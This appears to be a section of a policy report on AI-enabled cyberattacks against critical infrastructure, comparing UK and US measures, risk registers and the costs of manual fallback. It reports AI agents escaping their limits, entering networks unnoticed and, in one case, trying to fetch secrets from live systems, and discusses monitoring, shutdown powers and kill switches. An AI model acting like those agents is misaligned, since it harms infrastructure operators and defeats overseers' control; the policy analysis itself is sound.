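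In late November, attackers disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Benefit and pension payments still went out as normal, IBTimes UK reports, and the department promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. The case shows that an organisation can lose part of its systems and keep its main service running. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but the government had not said which ones, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than about continuity.

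#### Many failures at once

An operator's recovery plan often relies on help from a neighbour, a contractor or the manufacturer. The plan fails if all the operator's neighbours have the same flaw. Suppose that 50 utilities share five spare controllers. They will rarely run short while failures are scattered, but an attack that ruins one controller at each utility leaves 45 of them waiting. Each utility could keep its own spare, at ten times the cost, or the government could decide beforehand who gets the five. The second option is cheap, but officials would have to rank towns and hospitals.

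Csernatoni and Pawlak expect small infrastructure operators, hospitals and local councils to be the weakest points, because they have fewer technical staff and less spare equipment. They argue that these organisations need practical support as well as rules. They also recommend what they call asymmetric resilience for Europe, which means concentrating on absorbing attacks and recovering quickly instead of trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. A hostile state seeking leverage gains less from causing disruption if it is brief, but this reasoning doesn't apply to an uncontrolled agent that makes no such calculation.

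#### Finding and stopping uncontrolled agents

Arresting people won't stop an agent that nobody directed, so someone has to be able to see what it is doing and switch it off. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations to limit what their agents may do, record their actions, watch them while they run and suspend any whose behaviour changes. They doubt that certificates issued before release can replace these controls, since an agent that passes a test today may behave differently next month with a new tool.

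Agents also need computing power, hosting and sometimes money. Csernatoni and Pawlak see these as choke points and want the law to make clear who can cut a hostile user off from them. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC gave organisations similar advice about their own agents, telling them to restrict the agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. These measures work best where the owner of the computers cooperates, and are much less useful against an open-weight model running on hijacked machines.

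#### Reporting by AI developers

Laws on cyber incidents usually make the victim responsible for reporting. That is adequate if victims notice attacks, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, while the company had the records. The discontinuous framing therefore supports a duty on AI companies to report agents that escaped their limits, and preferably those that nearly did. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that governments need shared channels for these reports and a common way to classify the failures, or they may mistake the start of a wider campaign for an isolated malfunction.

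A deadline for reporting incidents achieves little on its own. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies were reporting incidents involving AI agents months after they happened. He cited an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health statistics portal, and argued that reporting rules need to be accompanied by monitoring that catches such behaviour as it occurs.

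#### Automated defence

Some attacks may be too fast for a security team, so the obvious response is to let a defensive AI system make some of the decisions. Beyond detection, Dubber and Lazar call for research into how to degrade an agent that is already loose. Csernatoni and Pawlak also expect governments to automate some of their countermeasures, and say that the question of how to govern defensive agents fighting hostile ones is largely unexplored.

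#### Limits on offensive systems

Dubber and Lazar accept that states will build cyber agents and propose counter-proliferation to stop others from getting them. Csernatoni and Pawlak go further and want the EU to press for international red lines against autonomous attacks on hospitals and civilian infrastructure, with political approval and a written risk assessment before any high-risk use. They concede that such a campaign needs credible deterrence behind it. The EU's own AI Act leaves a large gap here because it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and these are the agents that worry Dubber and Lazar most.

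Developers can also limit access themselves. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of companies and organisations that maintain critical software, and in June 2026 it added 150 organisations in 15 countries. This gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The head start may be short, since AISI found that two open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

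### Britain's preparations for both

The British government has not chosen between the framings. In the autumn of 2026 it announced some measures that fit the incremental framing, some that fit the discontinuous one, and some that fit both.

Much of the money is for doing familiar work faster. The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The service scans public bodies' internet-facing systems, according to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber attack fix times*, so the improvement may not carry over to controllers inside a plant. Two pilot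 projects using advanced AI had also helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems.

The Cyber Shield is harder to classify. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, proposed it in April as a way to find and repair flaws at machine speed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. That would be a faster version of patching, but the NCSC also envisages "blue" agents that defend systems in real time, working alongside "red" agents that look for weaknesses. Real-time defence makes most sense if attacks will be too fast for people to respond to. The first phase costs £60 million, of which £25 million is a fund for British companies with new ideas. The government is also considering a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which operators could use defensive agents in critical infrastructure.

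The timetable for the Shield is unclear. CPO Magazine (2026) reported that, as of July, the NCSC had not answered journalists who asked when the Shield would move from a blueprint to a working system. After the October Budget, James Mackay, chief executive of the training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security (2026) that nobody yet knew when the tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight.

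The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, whose job is to investigate and respond to what the Budget calls "rogue agentic incidents", belongs to the discontinuous framing. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports the government's view that serious incidents of this kind could unfold faster and have wider effects than existing response arrangements can handle. That view nearly matches the definition of the discontinuous framing, although the same government's cyber agency still describes AI-assisted attacks as old methods used at greater speed.

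| Measure | Money | What it mainly prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| NERV Centre | £70m | More attacks through known kinds of weakness |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Both |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Uncontrolled agents |
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Better evidence about what AI can do |
| Help for small and medium-sized businesses | £90m over three years | More attacks through known kinds of weakness |

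The Budget also announced £154 million for cyber defences, a total that includes the Shield. As announced, none of the five measures pays for handwheels, spare controllers or training in manual operation at a utility, so operators would have to pay for fallback equipment themselves. None is meant to keep cyber agents away from rogue actors either. The money therefore supports only one of Dubber and Lazar's three recommendations, defensive research.

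#### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would mostly turn incremental measures into law. According to the law firm Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), it would require essential services and more of their suppliers to meet security standards and keep contingency plans. These organisations would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and provide a report within 72 hours. Ministers could order organisations to take specific steps against a threat to national security, such as separating a high-risk network.

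In the October speech, Narayan promised to consider changes to address agents escaping human control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, UK public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that any reporting requirement might apply only to operators that had been attacked. That objection is strong, because victims can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed.

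The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. This partly answers Polo's complaint about powers, but the details of any duty on developers still depend on later rules.

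Critics disagree about how far the new powers reach. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that they would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Jack Miller argues in *Cyber security* that they are too weak, because they let the government gather information only once a "loss of oversight or control" has caused an incident. Both could be right if the powers cover many companies but apply in few circumstances. At HelmGuard, the security company where Miller works, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and was stopped by the company's defences. He writes that under the bill, a company would report a near miss like that voluntarily, if at all.

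Members of the House of Lords proposed more drastic changes. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government resisted. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers had been exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

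The bill was back before the Commons in late November, and on 1 December ITPro still described it as upcoming. The National Cyber Action Plan, which Jarvis had promised for the summer, was due the following week. It will include a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure providers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The ban fits the incremental framing because it removes the reward for human criminals. It would not deter a state or stop an uncontrolled agent. It also takes away an unreliable way of recovering locked data, which gives the operators it covers more reason to keep working backups.

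### American measures

CISA was already advising American operators on isolation and recovery before the latest AI models appeared. In May 2025 the agency, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy told operators to take OT off the public internet, separate it from office networks and practise running it by hand. They also told operators to test their backups, their standby systems and their ability to cut a plant off from other networks. The warning after the attacks in Poland added pressure on suppliers to change default passwords. Both framings support this advice, and the agencies could give it without predicting what AI will do.

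President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 is more of a departure. It commits the government to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. Kraprayoon and Ee take this as a sign that American policy now treats autonomous agents as tools for attack as well as defence. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that contractors will be among the first to use offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell a state's actions from a company's. The strategy doesn't strictly contradict Dubber and Lazar's first recommendation, because they want to keep agents from rogue actors and don't expect states to give them up. But a country that uses more agents has more of them to secure and more chances to lose control of one.

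Eight weeks after the strategy, American agencies and their allies published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", guidance with a different emphasis. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), the agencies advise organisations in critical infrastructure and defence to introduce agents gradually, monitor them closely and keep people in charge. They also warn about excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and unclear responsibility. An American power company could reasonably follow both documents by using agents in its offices first and in its control network last, though it would then not adopt them rapidly where attacks do the most harm.

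The US government has also restricted who can use the most capable models. In July 2026, Csernatoni and Pawlak reported that an export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

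### Where the framings agree and where they conflict

Network separation, tested backups and practice in recovery are worth having under either framing. A backup can restore a wiped controller whether a criminal, a state or a stray AI agent wiped it. The framings differ in how extensive the backup arrangements need to be. Under the incremental framing, an operator preparing for a single break-in can keep its backups with a cloud company and phone the manufacturer for help. Under the discontinuous framing, an operator expecting many failures at once needs copies on site, equipment to load them without an internet connection, and someone on each shift who has loaded them before.

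Replacing old systems competes with almost everything else for money. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by CPO Magazine, pointed to a finding by Britain's National Audit Office that half of the government's vulnerable old systems had no fully funded plan for repair. Money spent on defensive agents cannot also pay for those repairs. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the flaws that a national scanner found or whether the findings would disappear. A utility with two engineers, for example, may learn about 50 more weaknesses and still be able to fix only ten.

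Replacement can also make it harder to fall back on manual operation. A new pumping station may be easier to patch than the old one but have no handwheels, and the staff who could run the old one may retire when it closes. The operator can specify manual controls for the new station, which is much cheaper than adding them afterwards.

Automated defence conflicts with keeping a plant separate from outside networks. An agent that runs in the cloud needs a connection to the plant, and an attacker may be able to use the same connection. A one-way link can send readings out and let nothing back in, but then the agent can only monitor the plant. To stop an attack, the agent needs permission to make changes there, and an attacker who hijacked it would gain the same permission. If many utilities bought the same product, a flaw in it would expose them all.

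The agent could also make an honest mistake. Rik Ferguson, of the security company Forescout, supports the Cyber Shield but warned in the same collection of comments that a wrong defensive action in OT can be as disruptive as an attack. Suppose a water utility's agent decides 5,000 times a year whether to cut off a controller, and wrongly does so once in every 1,000 decisions. It needlessly stops the pumps five times a year. At £20,000 each, the mistakes cost £100,000. Suppose also that the agent would prevent any attack too fast for the staff, and that such an attack would cost £5 million:

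| Yearly chance of an attack too fast for staff | Expected loss the agent prevents | Cost of its mistakes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 worse |
| 2% | £100,000 | £100,000 | No difference |
| 5% | £250,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 better |

With these invented figures, installing the agent makes sense only for someone who expects frequent fast attacks. The utility could instead let the agent raise the alarm and leave the decision to a person. That avoids most needless stoppages but gives up some of the speed that justified buying the agent. The best arrangement may vary within one utility, since wrongly disconnecting an office laptop does far less harm than wrongly stopping a pump. Britain's proposed sandbox could produce real error rates to replace these guesses.

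Limits on the spread of AI can hurt defenders too. For a time, the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AISI had resumed that work by 12 October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. While the restriction lasted, the British government had less warning of what attackers might soon be able to do. A water company that uses a foreign model to find flaws in its systems could also lose access overnight because of a decision made abroad.

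Emergency shutdown powers could also disrupt essential services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill treats larger data centres as services that need protection, while Lord Clement-Jones's amendment would let ministers switch them off in a crisis. If ministers switched off a British data centre that held a hospital's records, staff would need the same paper forms and practised routines as if an attacker had done it. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supports such powers but says they solve only half the problem, because British infrastructure also depends on foreign technology companies. His company would gain if customers moved to British suppliers, but he is right that a minister in London cannot switch off an agent running on computers in another country.

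## Planning when it is unclear which framing is right

A plan has to cover the worst outcomes as well as the most likely ones. A hospital manager may expect the mains power to stay on all winter and still service the generators. Similarly, an official can accept the NCSC's forecast of faster attacks by known methods and still pay to prepare for a different outcome. The difficulty is deciding how much to spend, and which bad events are likely enough to justify any spending.

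### The reasonable worst case

Britain deals with this problem in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The July 2026 edition covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks. The Cabinet Office says these scenarios are not predictions.

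Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. They put the estimate in one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, and score the harm from "minor" to "catastrophic".

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register explained that analysts assess a malicious act by combining the attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability. An uncontrolled AI agent fits this method badly because nobody intends the attack. Officials could treat it as an accident instead, but they would have few past cases to work from and would be looking five years ahead at a technology that changes within months.

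The method also depends on what officials consider plausible. An internal paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required each scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. These requirements exclude fanciful scenarios, but they favour events that resemble earlier ones. Before Covid-19, officials based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). They have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

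A lack of precedent doesn't always rule a scenario out. *Cyber attack*, an entry in the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, describes a cyberattack that shuts down the whole electricity transmission system, even though Great Britain has never had a nationwide power cut and similar failures abroad had natural causes.

### Whether the register covers autonomous AI attacks

In July 2026 the UK government added a cyberattack on water infrastructure to its National Risk Register. In this scenario, a human attacker installs destructive malware in the operational technology of a single water company, which may need months to recover. Officials put the chance at 5 to 25 per cent and rated the harm "moderate", which allows for up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

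The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that can make sudden emergencies more likely or more serious. According to its guide to the register, AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry, which is the incremental framing. The guide does not include an autonomous AI attack among the new or most significant risks it describes.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis replied that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register already included them, but he did not promise to add them to the national one. He gave no probability or scale that a water company could use. The classified assessment may go further, since the government does not publish its most sensitive scenarios.

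Officials can reasonably answer that they plan for consequences that many causes share. A town needs the same tankers and bottled water whether a burst main, a hostile state or a stray AI agent stopped its pumps. Officials also raised the harm score for a general loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" in 2026, which gives planners a starting point for rehearsing a failure at many sites.

The cause of a water outage affects how many towns need tankers at once and whether engineers can safely restart the pumps. The UK government warns that its standard response could be overwhelmed if an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks. An AI agent that is still in the network could make an outage both that large and that long.

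### When fallback operation is worth buying

Suppose a water company can spend £10 million a year on better patching, £10 million a year on fallback operation, or both. Patching saves £40 million a year whichever framing is right. Fallback saves £5 million in an ordinary year, when it helps with routine breakdowns, and £1,000 million in a year when an attack stops many sites at once. If *p* is the chance of such a year, then in millions of pounds:

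Expected saving from fallback = 5 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p = 5 + 995p

Fallback pays for itself when this reaches 10, at a yearly chance of about 0.5 per cent (5 ÷ 995). It saves more than patching when the chance is above about 3.5 per cent (35 ÷ 995).

| Yearly chance of a many-site failure | Expected saving from fallback | Saving from patching | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £6m | £40m | Patching only |
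| 0.5% | £10m | £40m | Patching, as fallback only breaks even |
| 2% | £25m | £40m | Both, patching first |
| 3.5% | £40m | £40m | Both, in either order |
| 5% | £55m | £40m | Both, fallback first |

On the UK government's probability yardstick, "remote chance" covers probabilities from just above zero to about 5 per cent. An analyst could use that term for every row of this table, so a company told only that there is "a remote chance" doesn't know what to buy.

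The risk register's numerical bands would help more. They cover two years, so the yearly figures of 0.5 and 3.5 per cent become about 1 and 7 per cent. If officials put a many-site attack in the 0.2 to 1 per cent band, the company should not buy fallback. If they put it in the 1 to 5 per cent band, the company should buy both patching and fallback, starting with patching. Only the 5 to 25 per cent band would leave it unclear which to buy first.

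The calculation also assumes that £1 lost in a disaster matters no more than £1 lost on an ordinary day. A company that could not survive a loss of £1,000 million, or that gives extra weight to harm to its customers, might count that loss double. The two thresholds would then fall to about 0.25 and 1.8 per cent.

### Missing probabilities in American assessments

An operator can use these thresholds only if somebody estimates the probability. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies that oversee infrastructure to assess AI risks to their sectors. GAO examined all 17 assessments and reported in December 2024 that none of them measured both how much harm an event could do and how probable it was. Only one included any likelihoods. The agencies blamed a 90-day deadline and a shortage of data, and the homeland security department had not asked for likelihoods in its template.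 Partly because they had not measured the level of risk, the agencies behind ten of the 17 assessments did not match their proposed defences to particular risks at all.

A review by the department found that the agencies consistently expected AI to help adversaries expand and improve their current methods. The agencies had adopted this incremental framing without estimating the chance that it was wrong.

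The department issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. The department accepted the criticism and promised more guidance by 31 March 2025. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its requirement for yearly assessments. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, so the department could ask them for likelihoods without a new order.

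### The cost of each mistake

If governments prepare for a discontinuity that never comes, the worst consequence may be that nobody did the basic work. Many American water systems are already behind on it. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites a finding that more than 70 per cent of the systems EPA had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. A utility without a valid emergency plan needs one more urgently than it needs a defence against self-copying agents.

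Officials could also lose credibility. If the yearly chance of a many-site failure is 2 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that none will happen in ten years. An official who recommended fallback would then probably appear to have been wrong, even though the advice was good, and ministers might ignore the next warning. The official can limit the damage by publishing the estimate at the start and making clear that the scenario is not a forecast.

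If the discontinuity comes and governments have not prepared, they will have no time to build what they need. Manual operation, for example, takes equipment and practice. GAO told Congress in 2026 about a water system that had to stop pumping at one station after an attack and run by hand. This was possible only because staff knew how. In testimony that May, Virginia Wright urged EPA to have utilities develop manual operation in advance.

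The invented water company shows how the two mistakes compare. Suppose the yearly chance of a many-site failure is 0.2 per cent now and will jump to 5 per cent at some unknown date. The company could have fallback ready ten years too early or two years too late:

| | Cost of being ten years early | Cost of being two years late |
|---|---|---|
| New money pays for fallback | £30m | £90m |
| Fallback replaces patching | £330m | £30m |

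If new money pays for fallback, starting early costs only about £3 million a year, because fallback recovers most of its cost in ordinary years, and waiting is the more expensive mistake. If the company has to give up patching to pay for it, starting early costs £33 million a year and waiting is much cheaper. People who disagree about fallback may therefore be making different assumptions about budgets rather than AI. A government that wants utilities to prepare for a discontinuity should fund that preparation separately, because otherwise the utilities will probably take the money from basic work.

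The company can also reduce the risk of being late by doing the slow, cheap jobs now, such as writing down what experienced staff know and training one person on each shift. It could then wait for better evidence before buying the expensive equipment.

### Resilience when people disagree

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to plan without agreeing on a probability. They argue that AI is powerful but ordinary, like electricity, and that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. They doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it.

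"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to cope with whatever happens later. Many of the measures it proposes, such as early warning systems, AI incident reporting and support for defenders who adopt AI, would help in a wide range of futures. It also recommends placing defences at the systems attackers target. A water company, for example, would protect its pump controller rather than rely on an AI developer to stop its model from helping an attacker. The paper opposes restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because that would create single points of failure and deny defenders useful tools.

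The break-even calculation partly resolves their doubts about probability. The water company only has to judge whether the chance of a many-site failure is above 0.5 per cent, which is still hard but easier than agreeing on a figure. Whether the chance is 1 or 3 per cent, the company should buy both measures and start with patching.

People who expect faster change dispute that adoption will take decades. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already adopt AI quickly when they find it useful, even in cautious professions such as medicine. The objection is even stronger for attackers, because a criminal gang needs no regulator's approval and has no old equipment to replace, whereas utilities are subject to the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If attackers adopt AI in months and utilities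 take decades, much of the resilience will arrive too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers also need time to turn a good model into a working attack on a particular plant. The evidence so far on physical disruption supports this argument for large, well-run plants but not for simple equipment exposed to the internet.

A utility needs tested backups whichever framing is right, so this dispute matters less to it than to a government deciding whether to restrict models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor see such models as tools for defenders everywhere, while someone who expects faster change sees them as capable attackers that nobody can withdraw.

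### Evidence that should move money

Governments and operators can decide in advance what evidence would change their spending. That evidence is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. If a utility needs three years to build fallback systems, a wave of outages would come too late to be its first warning.

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to judge how much a sign should matter:

New odds = old odds × how many times likelier the sign is if a many-site failure is coming

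Suppose the water company first puts the yearly chance of a many-site failure at 0.3 per cent, too low to justify fallback. It then sees a sign that would be ten times as likely if such a failure were coming as if it were not. Its estimate rises to about 2.9 per cent, which justifies spending new money on fallback but not taking money from patching. A second sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 23 per cent and justify putting fallback first. This second increase is valid only if the two signs are independent, which two tests of similar AI models would not be.

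These signs would be practical to watch:

| Sign | Who could measure it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model takes control of a simulated plant while human defenders try to stop it | AISI | A model has finished a simulated plant attack, but without defenders |
| A model that anyone can download does the same | AISI | Two such models were four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking |
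| British infrastructure suffers more than 75 incidents a quarter, twice running | NCSC | About 50 a quarter in the year to May |
| One weakness interrupts service at ten or more utilities in a week | Regulators and sector information-sharing centres | Attackers did this to French food shops in October |
| An uncontrolled agent disrupts industrial equipment | AI developers and Britain's planned agent unit | Agents have entered company networks, with no known case in OT |

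The threshold of 75 allows for random variation. If incidents arrived independently at about 50 a quarter, the total would usually vary by about seven either way, so 75 would be very unusual. Real incidents come in clusters, which is why the sign requires two high quarters. The NCSC would also have to publish exact dates, because the five-month period that Computer Weekly gave for its 200 incidents would have caused a false alarm.

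The fourth sign may be closer for American utilities than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven states in July 2026. To judge whether the sign had appeared, EPA would need to know how many systems lost service and whether they shared a weakness, not just how many attacks there were.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the signs. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that a participant at a 2024 workshop on AI and infrastructure described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another. A utility could avoid this by making one executive responsible and approving the first year's fallback money in advance, to be released if a particular sign appears. Smaller utilities can't monitor AI tests themselves, so a regulator would have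 to tell them when to act.

The company should also be able to move money back. Suppose capable models have been free to download for two years and outages at utilities have not risen, even though regulators have looked for them properly. The company should then lower its estimate, keep the manual skills it has already paid for, and spend the next £10 million on replacing equipment it can no longer patch.
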